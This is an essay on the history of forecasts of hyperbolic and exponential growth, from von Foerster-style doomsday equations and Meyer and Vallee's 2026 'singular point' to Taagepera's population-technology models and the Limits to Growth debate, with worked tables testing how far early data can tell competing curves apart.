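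In *What We Must Do*, Platt proposed a cybernetic remedy. He wanted teams of scientists, on the scale of the wartime atomic project, to work on "feedback stabilization" for keeping the peace, much as von Foerster and his co-authors had wanted a thermostat for population. To show that this could be done quickly, he noted that more than half of the major social innovations since 1940 had taken effect within twelve years. Lederberg was wary of the comparison with the atomic project. He argued that the project had started from the false belief that Hitler was racing to build the same weapon, so it was a magnificent solution to a problem that did not exist. Platt also drew up a table of world crises by severity and date, which Sotbag reproduces in Spanish in *La política de los límites de la naturaleza*. Nuclear escalation heads the columns for the next five years and the next twenty. In the column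 for 20 to 50 years ahead, the entry means "solved or dead".

### Fuller, McHale, Dovring and Toffler

The American designer Buckminster Fuller had been drawing acceleration charts since before the war. Principia Cybernetica Web credits him with the word "ephemeralization", which means doing more and more with less and less material and effort. Like Platt, he often illustrated change with travel times. In the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Accelerating Acceleration*, he recalls that letters from his father, a Boston leather importer, took two months to reach Argentina and three to reach India. The artist John McHale worked with Fuller on an inventory of world resources in the 1960s and published many such charts in *The Future of the Future* (1969).

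Fuller's 1946 chart plotted the discovery of the chemical elements over time as a measure of how fast knowledge was growing. It was poor evidence for unending acceleration, because only about ninety elements occur naturally and the curve had to flatten once chemists had found them all, however fast the rest of science was moving.

Folke Dovring, an economist at the University of Illinois, tried to turn the general impression into a theory in a 1969 article on "the principle of acceleration". A historian agreed with him in a comment in the same journal, arguing that over periods long enough to smooth out local fluctuations, population and productive capacity had accelerated at least since people mastered fire, and that only "historical myopia" could make anyone date the acceleration from the Industrial Revolution. However, the historian was contrasting acceleration with straight-line growth,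 and an exponential curve also accelerates in that sense, so the comment doesn't show that growth was hyperbolic.

*Future Shock* (1970), by the journalist Alvin Toffler, brought these ideas to millions of readers. Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into roughly 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. Humanity had spent some 650 of them in caves, and most of the goods in daily use dated from the 800th. He also retold the history of top speeds, from the camel caravan to the space capsule. Toffler was more interested in how rapid change affected people than in where the curves would end, and by "future shock" he meant the stress and disorientation of too much change in too short a time. He placed the limit in the human nervous system, which Platt's list had left out. According to Potts, worry about the environment began to displace public faith in technological progress from the early 1970s.

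### Can early data tell the curves apart?

An invented example shows how little the early part of a curve reveals about the rest of it. A quantity grows from 1 to 32 in the first fifty years of records. One forecaster fits a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200, another an exponential, and a third a hyperbolic curve with an exponent e of 0.05. All three curves pass through both figures.

| Year | Logistic, ceiling 200 | Exponential | Hyperbolic, e = 0.05 |
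|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 40 | 16.9 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 100 | 176 | 1,024 | 2,120 |
| 150 | 199 | 32,768 | 430,000 |
| 314 | 200 | 2.8 billion | Infinite |

In the first fifty years, neither the logistic nor the hyperbolic curve differs from the exponential by more than about 7 per cent. The population estimates behind the doomsday equation deviate from their own best-fit curve by about as much. With data of similar quality, all three forecasters could reasonably claim a good fit. Yet their forecasts differ by a factor of twelve for year 100 and about two thousand for year 150. A higher ceiling would be even harder to detect, because a logistic curve that levelled off at 1,000 would stay within about 1.2 per cent of the exponential throughout the fifty years.

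Growth rates distinguish the curves better than levels do, as the population record showed. In year 50 the logistic curve is growing by 6.3 per cent a year, the exponential by 7.2 and the hyperbolic by 7.9. But if two measurements ten years apart are each wrong by 7 per cent in opposite directions, the calculated rate is off by about 1.4 percentage points, more than the gap between the exponential rate and either of the others.

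Waiting shows fairly quickly which curve the quantity is following. By year 70 the logistic curve is 30 per cent below the exponential, an obvious gap. But by then the quantity has already reached 45 per cent of its ceiling, so the forecast comes too late to be much use.

Forecasters therefore had to look for evidence outside the curve, as Price did when he counted people and Platt when he invoked the speed of light. Robert Keyes reasoned similarly about computing in IEEE Spectrum (1969). He reported that smaller circuits might otherwise have made computer logic a thousand times faster, but that heat would stop it after roughly another factor of ten. Heat did become the obstacle, but the clocks that pace a computer's operations sped up about a hundredfold before they stalled in the mid-2000s, so Keyes had set the limit about ten times too low.

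Computing kept growing through the stall because engineers ran more and more processors in parallel. In 1965 Platt reported that designers expected a further gain of 10 or 100 times and did not seem to expect another gain of 100,000 times within twenty years. They were nearly right for those twenty years, since the fastest machine of 1985 was about 600 times as fast as the fastest of 1964. The gain passed 100,000 times about a decade later and is now in the hundreds of billions.

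## Meyer and Vallee extend the curve from population to technology

An envelope curve is exponential only if new inventions keep arriving at a steady rate, as Ayres assumed. François Meyer and Jacques Vallee thought the rate was increasing. In *The dynamics of long-term growth* (1975), published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, they argued that technology had grown along much the same kind of hyperbola as world population, and concluded that this trend could not continue.

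### From brains to engines

Meyer was a French philosopher who had been writing about acceleration since *L'accélération évolutive* (1947). He returned to it in an article for the *Encyclopédie française* in 1958 and in a book, *La surchauffe de la croissance* ("The Overheating of Growth"), in 1974. Vallee, also French, trained as an astronomer before turning to computers. In the 1970s he worked on computer conferencing at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California, though he is better known for his books on UFOs. The Institute filed the 1975 article as its paper P-32 under Meyer's name alone. Vallee's omission may be a cataloguer's shortcut, but the argument reads like a continuation of Meyer's earlier work.

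Sotbag's article on the limits of nature reproduces several examples from Meyer's 1974 book. In one of them, according to Sotbag, the land that feeds one hunter-gatherer can feed 5 herders, 500 people who farm with a plough, 2,500 who farm with a cart (probably a mistranslation of *charrue*, the French for a heavy plough) and 15,000 who use modern intensive methods. Meyer also found that growth in the motive power available to people had accelerated over four thousand years, much as population growth had. He extended the pattern back before humans with an index of brain development that runs from 0.07 for rodents through 0.4 or 0.5 for the lower monkeys and 0.7 or 0.8 for apes to 2.8 for humans.

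The brain figures are poor evidence. Rodents, monkeys and apes are all alive today, and none descends from the one before it in the list, so the sequence partly comes from ranking animals by how much they resemble us. The food figures are better, but the shape of a curve depends on when each step happened, and Sotbag gives no dates.

Meyer joined biology to technology because he thought technology had taken over from biology. Anatomically, humans are one of some four million recorded species. But he compared each technical achievement to a new species, since it lets people live in a new way without evolving a new body, and this happens far faster than anatomy can change. The comparison explains why human expansion could speed up so much, but not why the growth should follow any particular equation.

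### Rejecting the exponential

Meyer complained that most writers on population still treated its growth as compound interest, although the percentage rate had been rising since the seventeenth century. Compound interest is a poor fit to the averages of published estimates in *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014). World population was about 198 million in the year 400 and 635 million in 1700. An exponential curve through those two figures gives only 809 million for 1970, when there were about 3.7 billion people. On the same averages, population grew by 0.4 per cent a year in the eighteenth century, 0.6 in the nineteenth, 0.9 from 1900 to 1950 and 1.9 from 1950 to 1970.

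Sandberg reports that Meyer and Vallee found faster-than-exponential growth in many branches of technology, including power, manufacturing, speed and typesetting. They thought the growth was probably hyperbolic and that smaller logistic curves, one for each technology, made up the hyperbola.

A hyperbolic envelope requires more from inventors than an exponential one. In a hypothetical example, every new technology improves performance tenfold before it stalls. If each one lasts a century, the envelope is exponential. If the first lasts a century and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, the envelope is hyperbolic, and the thirteenth technology would have to appear, spread and become obsolete in nine days. So a replacement has to arrive whenever an old technology stalls, and each replacement has to stall sooner than the last. One of the four series had already stopped fitting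 the pattern when the article came out, since nobody had beaten the speed Apollo 10 reached six years earlier, in 1969.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. In doubly exponential growth, the percentage rate grows exponentially, yet the quantity stays finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which examines AI systems that help to develop better AI, calls faster-than-exponential curves that stay finite an important and neglected class. Showing that growth is faster than exponential, as Meyer did for population, therefore doesn't establish that it becomes infinite at some date.

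### The "singular point" of 2026

Taagepera lists the 1975 article among several studies that found or confirmed an equation of the form

P = a/(D − t)^M

This is the doomsday equation written with different letters. P is world population, D is the date when population becomes infinite, and a and M are constants. Taagepera calls the equation "quasi-hyperbolic" when M is not exactly 1. According to the writer Micah Hanks in the Gralien Report, Meyer and Vallee put the infinity in 2026 and called it a "singular point". That is an ordinary mathematical term, as "singularity" had been for von Foerster.

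The doomsday equation also gives 2026, and Meyer and Vallee may have taken the date from it. Meyer very probably came to the curve itself independently. The French geologist André Cailleux had noticed in 1951 that world population fitted a quasi-hyperbolic equation, and Taagepera counts Meyer's 1958 encyclopedia article among the works that found the pattern again. Both came before the doomsday article. Studies from 1958 to 1979 put the infinity anywhere between 2005 and 2027, so a fresh calculation could easily have missed 2026. But anyone who fitted the same curve to the same few compilations of population estimates would have got a similar date. Taagepera describes the pattern as "repeatedly rediscovered or confirmed", which fits either explanation.

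In passages that Hanks quotes, Meyer and Vallee call the forecast of infinite growth in a finite time "absurd" and expect that "some damping effect will take place very soon", through either "soft regulation" or catastrophe. Their reasoning is sound but, like any argument from a finite-time singularity, it shows only the date by which growth must slow. They considered how this would happen to be beyond the scope of their study, and by "soft regulation" they presumably meant any gradual slowing that did not involve a disaster.

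Soft regulation of population had already begun, since the growth rate had stopped rising in the 1960s. Progress in travel had slowed too, for the reasons Platt gave, not because of a catastrophe. But computing, by most measures, kept growing exponentially for decades. Meyer and Vallee had good grounds for expecting each hyperbola to break, but weaker grounds for expecting every technology to slow down at about the same time.

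### Infinity and superhuman machines

Hanks presents the article as an early forecast of the technological singularity and notes that its date, 2026, is close to the one he attributes to Ray Kurzweil, 2029. But Meyer and Vallee plotted human progress, in engines, factories and printing, and were not predicting machines that would outthink people. They concluded that growth had to have slowed down by 2026, whereas forecasters of superhuman machines usually expect growth to speed up after the machines arrive.

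Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a "weak" singularity, when machine intelligence passes human intelligence, from a "strong" one, when it approaches infinity in finite time. In his illustration, human intelligence is 100 times that of today's machines, which double their performance every 18 months. The machines catch up after about ten years and then take over their own design. Their growth becomes hyperbolic, and the strong singularity follows 2.2 years later. If human intelligence is instead 1,000 times that of today's machines, they need another five years to catch up, but the gap between the two singularities stays the same.

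In Kendiukhov's model, growth becomes hyperbolic because machines overtake people, whereas in Meyer and Vallee's account it had been hyperbolic for centuries without any such event. Kendiukhov also points out that growth never reaches infinity if progress depends only on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. He treats his dates as illustrations, which is sensible because he measures intelligence by processor speed.

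Later writers have tended to group all the predicted dates together. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2007) lists von Foerster's 2026 for population beside Vinge's 2005 to 2030 for machine intelligence, as if they were estimates of the same event. Vallee himself later adopted the newer term. Hanks describes a radio interview, recorded long after 1975, in which Vallee expected something to happen around 2030 and hoped that "this Singularity will be a good one". The interview is decent evidence of his later views, but not of what he meant by a singular point in 1975.

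### People and skills

Judging by Sandberg's summary, Meyer and Vallee had curves for population and technology but no equation connecting them. Rein Taagepera, an Estonian-born political scientist at the University of California, Irvine, published such an equation in 1976 in the yearbook *General Systems*. The date in his paper's title, "Crisis around 2005 A.D.?", is two decades earlier than Meyer and Vallee's.

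He let P stand for population and T for technology, by which he also meant skill at organising a society. More people means more possible inventors, and better technology lets the Earth support more people:

dP/dt = k T^n P

dT/dt = h P^m T

The constants k and h set the pace of growth. The exponent n measures how strongly technology speeds up population growth, and m measures how strongly population speeds up the growth of technology. If either P or T were held constant, the other would grow exponentially, so neither equation has a singularity by itself.

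To see what they do together, divide the first equation by the second, which removes time:

dP/dT = (k/h) × T^(n−1) / P^(m−1)

Then collect the P terms on one side and the T terms on the other and integrate. On the assumption that there is no technology when there are no people, the result is

k T^n = (hn/m) P^m

Technology is therefore tied to population at every moment. Putting this into the first equation gives

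dP/dt = (hn/m) P^(1+m)

This is the hyperbolic law with exponent e = m, and its solution is P = a/(D − t)^(1/m). Technology follows the same kind of curve and also becomes infinite at t = D.

The model explains the coalition effect, which von Foerster and his co-authors had assumed. It also addresses the objection that their equation counted people who could never have communicated. Taagepera replies that major inventions only had to spread among the main population centres of Eurasia faster than the population doubled. After the year 400, doubling took about a thousand years, so even camel caravans were fast enough.

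T drops out of the final equation, so Taagepera never had to measure it. That is convenient, because technology has no natural unit, but it also means that a good fit to population figures tests only half of the theory. (The economist Michael Kremer published the version with n = m = 1 in 1993.)

The value of m offers a clue to how invention works. Taagepera argues that m should be 1 if only the number of inventors mattered, and larger if inventors also stimulated one another. His later fit gives 1.43, which suggests that they did, but the earlier studies he cites imply values between 1 and about 1.35, so the estimate depends heavily on which centuries the fit includes.

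In 1979 he added limits. According to Sandberg, the new model had a maximum rate of population growth, a stock of nonrenewable resources, and a population size above which extra people no longer speeded up invention. While population and technology are small and resources plentiful, growth is still hyperbolic. What happens next depends on which limit comes first:

- If resources run short, the population levels off and probably declines.
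- If recycling becomes effective, or resource use per person stabilises, before then, hyperbolic growth continues until it meets one of the other limits.
- If the population becomes large while resources remain, its growth turns doubly exponential. Technology is then growing exponentially and keeps raising the population's growth rate, though only until that rate reaches its maximum.

None of these paths reaches infinity, but Taagepera noted that they do include crises, because the model can switch very quickly from one kind of growth to another. Meyer and Vallee had left this out. In his model, their choice between soft regulation and catastrophe becomes largely a question of whether recycling can outpace depletion, and nobody had the numbers needed to calculate the answer.

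### Towers of exponentials

A different explanation of the hyperbola came from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna where scientists from both sides of the Cold War worked together. Kriegel and Mende, of the East German Academy of Sciences, and Grauer, of IIASA, set out a general law for large systems in *An Evolutionary Analysis of World Energy Consumption and World Population* (1983).

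They imagined a chain of systems in which each level sets the growth rate of the level below. If the top level is constant, the next grows exponentially, the one under that doubly exponentially, and so on. If the chain is endless and every level is identical to the one above it, each level's percentage growth rate is proportional to its own size, which produces the simple hyperbola. The table shows how the bottom level grows in chains of different lengths. In each case it starts at 1 and initially grows by 1 per cent a year.

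| Year | One growing level (exponential) | Two levels | Three levels | Endless chain (hyperbola) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 10 | Infinite |

Kriegel and colleagues were reassured by how quickly the chain approaches the hyperbola, since three levels come within 1 per cent of it at the halfway point. The last row matters more to the question of a singularity, because with three levels the quantity has reached only about 10 when the hyperbola becomes infinite, and no chain of finite length has a singularity. A real hierarchy could therefore match a hyperbola for most of its history without ever reaching a singularity.

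They then added a ceiling, B. In slightly different letters from theirs, the law is

dx/dt = A x^p (B − x)^q

which is the ordinary logistic equation when p and q are both 1. For world population they found a p of about 3, assumed that q was the same, and got a ceiling of about 10 billion people.

Most of that forecast comes from the assumptions. In this equation, with p and q both equal to 3, the percentage growth rate always peaks when x is two-fifths of the ceiling. Kriegel and colleagues placed the peak in 1975, when there were about 4 billion people, so the ceiling had to be about 10 billion. The rate actually peaked in the 1960s, when there were a little over 3 billion people. The same rule would then give a ceiling of around 8 billion, which the world has already reached. Halving q lowers the ceiling to 7 billion and doubling q raises it to 16 billion, yet the curve fits the past equally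 well. They admitted that the available data could not test their choice.

Meyer and Vallee also left the years from 1914 to 1949 out of the fit, assuming that wars and depression had only delayed growth, by about 17 years for population and 21 for energy. They saw the energy crisis of the 1970s as another temporary interruption, so they predicted over 20 per cent more energy use in 2000 than IIASA's high scenario did. Actual use was well below that scenario.

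### Taagepera's tamed hyperbola

Taagepera came back to the problem in 2014, by which time world population had been falling behind every published hyperbola for years. He thought the earlier studies had put the infinity too late because they included data from after 1900, when the slowdown had already begun. Using only the years from 400 to 1900, he got

P = 34.3 billion/(1980 − t)^0.70

This matches the average estimates within about 5 per cent, apart from a surge before the Black Death, the losses after it and another surge around 1850. It makes the population infinite in 1980. Von Foerster and his co-authors had used two thousand years of estimates and got a date nearly half a century later. The date is therefore far less certain than their stated margin of five and a half years suggested.

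To keep the good fit and lose the infinity, Taagepera replaced the time remaining with a logarithm:

P = 3.83 billion/[ln(1.28 + E)]^0.70, where E = exp[(1980 − t)/22.9]

Long before 1980, E is very large, so the logarithm is almost exactly (1980 − t)/22.9 and the formula reduces to the earlier hyperbola. Long after 1980, E shrinks towards zero, the logarithm approaches ln 1.28, and the population levels off at 10.2 billion. For 2026 the formula gives 8.0 billion, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion. That is a respectable result for a curve from 2014, but a twelve-year forecast isn't a hard test because world population changes slowly.

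The formula fits growth rates less well. It predicts a peak of 1.6 per cent a year in 1977 or 1978, whereas the real rate peaked in the 1960s at over 2 per cent. Taagepera attributes the difference to populations catching up after the Second World War. Before the year 400 the curve fails, giving 47 million people in 10,000 BC when the average estimate is 3.6 million. Because the population did not grow in the first four centuries AD, he suggests that an earlier cycle of growth had reached its own limit.

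He also revised the theory behind the curve. In the 1976 model technology acted directly on population. In the new one it raises the Earth's carrying capacity, the number of people the planet can support at a given time, and population grows towards that moving limit:

- Population: dP/dt = kP(C − P)
- Carrying capacity: dC/dt = gT^n(U − C)
- Technology: dT/dt = hP^mT

Here C is the present carrying capacity, U is the most it can ever be, and g is another rate constant. The feedback still runs from people to technology to capacity and back to people, but capacity now has an upper limit. On his figures, capacity was about 1.5 times the population in the year 400 and rose to 2.26 times by about 1920, after which the population began to catch up.

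Taagepera calculated those capacities from the population curve by assuming that the first equation was true, so they can't also be evidence for it. He acknowledges that the model also leaves out contraception and the choice of smaller families. These were what actually slowed the growth. The remaining test was whether the technology implied by the second equation would also satisfy the third. His preliminary results suggested that it would before 1900, but that the two equations were inconsistent after 1950.

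## Forrester's world model and The Limits to Growth

Meyer and Vallee expected something to damp accelerating growth but did not work out what it would be. The American engineer Jay Forrester had already tried to work this out in July 1970, using a computer model of the world. His method, system dynamics, simulates how stocks, flows and feedback loops interact. In most of his simulations, the world outgrew its limits and then declined. Critics soon noticed that this result depended heavily on how little technology could do in his model.

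### Forrester and the Club of Rome

Forrester helped develop random-access memory for early computers before he began simulating companies and cities at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) argued that the obvious remedies for the problems of companies and cities often fail or make things worse, and that the same was true of national and world problems.

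The Club of Rome gave Forrester the chance to model the world. The Club grew out of a meeting in Rome in April 1968, where the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei brought together thirty scientists, officials and businessmen to discuss poverty, pollution, unemployment and other problems as connected. Forrester attended the Club's meeting in Bern on 29 June 1970 and built his first world model for a conference at MIT that opened three weeks later, on 20 July. He published it as *World Dynamics* in 1971. When a reviewer called the Club its sponsor, Forrester replied in *Science* that the book was "an unsponsored personal effort". A copy of his letter survives in a file with a statement on world modelling by the sociologist Coleman (1972).

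The Club did commission the next model, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for it. *Les limites à la croissance dans un monde global* (Vieille Blanchard, 2011) puts the budget at $200,000. Dennis Meadows, who was 28, led a team of 17 young researchers at MIT. He had already stated in his funding proposal that growth could not continue indefinitely on a finite planet, so the team took it as a premise that limits existed and could investigate only how growth would end.

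*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to general readers. According to Gordon (1976), an economist at Resources for the Future, the book came out on 2 March 1972 with a ceremony at the Smithsonian Institution, and more than 2.4 million copies were in print four years later.

### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, and a flow is the rate at which it does so. Forrester used the example of filling a glass of water, which anyone can understand because it has only one stock. He thought intuition fails when there are five. His world model, later called World2, has five stocks: population, capital, natural resources, pollution and the share of capital devoted to agriculture.

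The modeller builds the simulation in four steps:

1. Give each stock a value for 1900.
2. Write an equation for its flows. For population this is P(next) = P(now) + DT × (births − deaths), where DT is a short interval of time.
3. Link the flows to the other stocks. In World2, deaths equal the population times a normal death rate times four multipliers, for living standards, food, pollution and crowding. A multiplier of 2 doubles the number of deaths.
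4. Calculate every flow, update every stock and repeat until 2100.

*Malthus in, Malthus out?* (Julien and Freeman, 1974) explains that the multipliers come from tables, so their effects need not be linear. For example, extra food greatly prolongs life where people are hungry but hardly at all where they are well fed.

These links form feedback loops. Factories produce machines for more factories, which is positive feedback. Population growth leaves less food for each person and so raises the death rate, which is negative feedback. Some links act after a delay. A baby takes about fifteen years to become old enough to have children, and a pollutant may take twenty years to cause cancer.

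The Meadows team's model, World3, has the same basic structure but more detail. It divides the population into three age groups, adds schools and hospitals, and makes births depend partly on how many children people want. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* puts the number of equations at 150.

Meadows and colleagues called past population growth "super-exponential", but they attributed it to falling death rates rather than to von Foerster's coalitions. As death rates fell, the positive loop of births came to outweigh the negative loop of deaths. Falling death rates can raise the growth rate only up to a limit, so this explanation does not imply a singularity.

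### One run from start to finish

The team's "standard run" assumes no major change in how the world works. It starts with 1.6 billion people in 1900 and reaches 3.5 billion in 1970, close to the historical figures. Industry grows faster than population. By 1970 the simulated world has used only about 5 per cent of the nonrenewable resources it had in 1900, and the rest would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use.

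Growth then speeds up the depletion. As the best ores run out, industry has to put more of its capital into mining and has less left for making goods. Under the constants that Julien and Freeman criticize, this leads to collapse. Industrial capital lasts 14 years on average, so about 7 per cent of it wears out each year. It takes three dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, and consumers always take 43 per cent of the output.

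| Share of industrial capital tied up in obtaining resources | Output needed to replace worn-out capital | Output consumed | Output left for food, services and growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 43% | 36% |
| Half | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 62% | 57% | 43% | Nothing |

Well before the last row, investment falls below what is needed to replace old machines. Capital shrinks, which reduces output, and the loop that had made industry grow now runs in reverse. Farms lose fertilizer and fuel, and hospitals lose supplies. The population keeps rising for a while because it includes many young people, but then hunger and poor medical care raise the death rate.

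The delays make the system overshoot. If a warning arrives twenty years after pollution has passed a safe level, pollution growing by 1 per cent a year is by then 22 per cent above that level. At 7 per cent a year, the rate at which world industrial production was growing in the 1960s, it is almost four times the safe level. Overshoot need not cause a collapse, because a quantity that has passed its limit could fall back to it. In the standard run this can't happen, because the boom has used up the ores that supported it.

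Meadows and colleagues left the vertical scales off their graphs and wrote that the exact timing had no meaning, though they were confident that growth would stop before 2100. Julien and Freeman nevertheless used the graph to date the sharp fall in population to around the 2030s. In Forrester's basic run, population peaks around 2020. These dates are close to 2026, when the doomsday equation has population reaching infinity, but Forrester and the Meadows team had population growth run into a limit instead.

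### Raising the limits one at a time

The obvious reply was that technology would raise the limits, so the team tried that too:

| Run of World3 | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resources run short |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage, as farmland runs out |
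| The same, with crop yields doubled | Pollution again |
| Perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Food shortage, up to twenty years later |
| All of these together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution at once, before 2100 |

In each of these runs from the third onwards, the improvements begin in 1975. The team avoided collapse only by deliberately stopping the growth of population and industrial capital. Holding population constant was not enough, because capital kept growing and used up the resources. With both held constant and the new technologies in place, the simulated world became nearly stable. When the team delayed the same policies until 2000, the simulation ended in collapse.

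Nearly every technological improvement in the runs is a single jump, so they test technology less thoroughly than they appear to. If pollution per unit of output is cut to a quarter, output can double twice before pollution returns to its earlier level, which takes about twenty years at 7 per cent growth a year. A fixed improvement can only delay the effects of exponential growth. The team therefore largely built the collapse into these runs by letting industry grow exponentially while technology improved only once.

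Vieille Blanchard found that, with optimistic assumptions about resources and pollution, even Forrester's simpler model, World2, could produce growth that levelled off without a collapse. Forrester rejected that outcome because it left too many people living too poorly. He preferred a run in which the world deliberately invested less, had fewer children and grew less food, which brought the quality of life back to about its 1950 level.

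### Giving technology its own growth

Several critics asked why population and industry should grow exponentially in these models while technology did not. The economist Carl Kaysen argued that exponential technology would remove the constraints on growth. At the University of Sussex, William Page thought it reasonable to treat usable mineral reserves as expanding, perhaps even exponentially. William Nordhaus, also an economist, rewrote Forrester's model with technical progress and substitutes for scarce materials. According to Vieille Blanchard, Nordhaus found that consumption per person could be six times as high in 2060 as in 1980. This is growth of about 2.3 per cent a year, which is rapid but does not produce a singularity.

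Robert Boyd, then at the University of California and later known for his work on cultural evolution, modified World2 in a short 1972 article in *Science*, "World Dynamics: A Note". As Vieille Blanchard describes it, Boyd added technology as a new variable that increased food production and reduced pollution as it rose. Once it had quadrupled, a given standard of living no longer required any natural resources. The simulated world grew into a lasting equilibrium with a high standard of living instead of collapsing.

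Boyd also made the birth rate fall faster as living standards rise, and limited how far more food can raise it, so the new result isn't due to technology alone. His assumption about resources is extreme, since even a very advanced economy needs some materials, but so is Forrester's assumption that technology would not improve by itself. Boyd and Forrester got opposite futures from models with mostly the same feedback loops.

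"Parameters of Technological Growth", a later paper in *Science*, took the idea further and argued that exponentially growing technology would eventually dominate every other parameter. Whether it would do so depends on how fast technology grows. Suppose a resource would last 250 years at today's rate of use, as in the standard run, and output grows by 4 per cent a year. A supply that would last R years at today's rate of use lasts ln(1 + gR)/g years if use grows at a rate g.

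| What technology does | How long the resource lasts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 60 years |
| Doubles the supply and cuts use per unit of output to a quarter, once | About 110 years |
| Cuts use per unit of output by 3% every year | About 125 years |
| Cuts it by 4% every year | 250 years |
| Cuts it by 5% every year | For ever |

In the last row, total use falls by 1 per cent a year and all future use adds up to 100 years' worth at today's rate, so output can keep growing without exhausting the resource. At 3 per cent, technology also improves exponentially, but not fast enough to keep up with demand. It has to outpace demand for every essential resource, and there may be a physical limit to how far use can fall.

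The same feedback structure can therefore produce very different futures. If technology is fixed or improves only in jumps, growth ends in collapse. In Boyd's version, where technology keeps improving and prosperity lowers the birth rate, growth levels off. If technology grows without limit and outpaces every shortage, output can grow exponentially forever. Output would reach infinity at a finite date only if technology also improved faster as the population or economy grew, as it does in Taagepera's equations. World2 has no such loop. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Model 8*, a teaching version of Forrester's model, likewise states that without technological progress the model "cannot grow towards infinity".

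### The modellers' reply

Meadows and colleagues did not include technology as a single variable because birth control pills, high-yield grains, television and offshore oil rigs affect different parts of the world in different ways. They entered each one separately, which is a sensible way to model the effects of inventions. But inventions all come from research, and a richer society can pay for more of it. By treating each technology as a change from outside the model, the team left out this positive feedback.

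Their main defence was that a model's structure matters more than its numbers. Large errors in the data, they wrote, would usually change the date of a collapse but not whether it happened. The physicist Dennis Gabor argued similarly in *Science* in April 1972 that the results hardly depended on the details of Forrester's assumptions. Martin Shubik of Yale, whose hostile review had started the exchange, answered that Forrester had offered no evidence of this insensitivity, and that it would not necessarily be a virtue. If a model barely responds to changes in its assumptions, it probably has the wrong variables, and if it responds strongly, it needs better data than anyone has.

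Julien and Freeman give an example of how much the numbers could matter. If industrial capital lasted 21 years instead of 14, it would build up faster, and the Meadows team calculated that the collapse would have come in 1970. The team concluded that 14 years was about right. This example challenges the dates more than the claim about structure, which Boyd's article does challenge. He changed the structure by adding a new variable, and by the modellers' own principle that should have mattered more than any wrong number.

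The argument from delays is stronger. In the resource example above, technology starts improving at once and costs nothing. If the 5 per cent improvement starts thirty years late, output has more than tripled by then, and a resource that would have lasted for ever runs out after about 116 years. World3's failure when the policies start in 2000 illustrates the same danger. Faster technology helps only if people develop and install it before the shortage does its damage.

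Many economists thought that prices would solve resource shortages, because people look for substitutes when a scarce material becomes expensive. According to Julien and Freeman, the Meadows team replied that their model did not need prices, since it already linked changes in supply directly to society's response. Coleman agreed with the economists that prices bring in substitutes, but warned that they may rise only shortly before a resource is exhausted, when a replacement is still years away. He also expected technology to do much to bring demand into balance with the Earth's resources.

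Forrester gave little ground. Bardi notes that Nordhaus's 1973 attack ran to 27 pages and Forrester's reply to 21. In an interview for Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974), Forrester was asked about the psychologist B. F. Skinner's complaint that most reviewers had misunderstood him or refused to face the issues he raised. Forrester said he felt much the same about the reviews of *World Dynamics* and *The Limits to Growth*.

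The argument went on for decades. In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus (1992) recalled a "ferocious debate" and returned to it. In 1973, Robert Ayres, who had promoted envelope curves in the 1960s, took the optimistic side in a public debate against Alexander King of the Club of Rome. But in the subtitle of *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) asked whether exponential growth was ending.

Later versions of World3 let several technologies improve year after year. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, compared real data with four runs of the version published in 2004. The data came closest to two runs. One assumes more abundant resources and ends in collapse, while the other assumes rapid technological progress and declines much more gently. The two runs had not yet diverged enough for the data to distinguish them, the same difficulty Price and Platt had faced with S-curves.

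### McCarthy's memo

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and led Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, responded in a short memo, *On Limits to Growth* (1973), which he kept among his computer files. The copy dated March 1975, *On Limits to Growth* (1975), has the same wording.

McCarthy began with the two ways people conclude that something is growing exponentially. They may have a theory that its growth is proportional to its size, as with bacteria that have plenty of food or an industrial economy with plenty of labour and materials. Or they may fit an exponential curve to the data, which he called partly arbitrary because other curves might fit just as well.

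Either method can mislead. A theory that leaves out a limit will fit the data perfectly until the limit takes effect, as when the bacteria reach the walls of their dish. To show how curve fitting can mislead, McCarthy recalled Mark Twain's joke that, because the Mississippi was losing its bends and getting shorter, one could calculate when there would be no river left. In McCarthy's own example, someone who extended the growth of American beef production from 1870 to 1890 might have predicted that by 1930 every American would have to eat a cow a day.

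The beef example matters most to his case because appetite, rather than a shortage of cows, stops consumption from growing. McCarthy thought the Meadows team had missed this by having society reinvest a fixed share of its output however rich it became. He compared them to someone who watches a man eat dinner, calculates that he will burst if he never stops, and proposes to make him stop. The man will stop when he is full, and McCarthy expected investment to stop similarly once more goods no longer benefited people, so the question was whether the next increase was worth having.

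Gordon made a similar argument about incomes. World output per person was about $900 in 1974. If it kept growing by 3.1 per cent a year, it would reach $42,000 by 2100 and more than $9 million by 2276. He thought people would change their minds about what they wanted money for well before then. Like Platt, he considered an S-curve much more likely than endless exponential growth, but he expected changing preferences to cause much of the levelling off.

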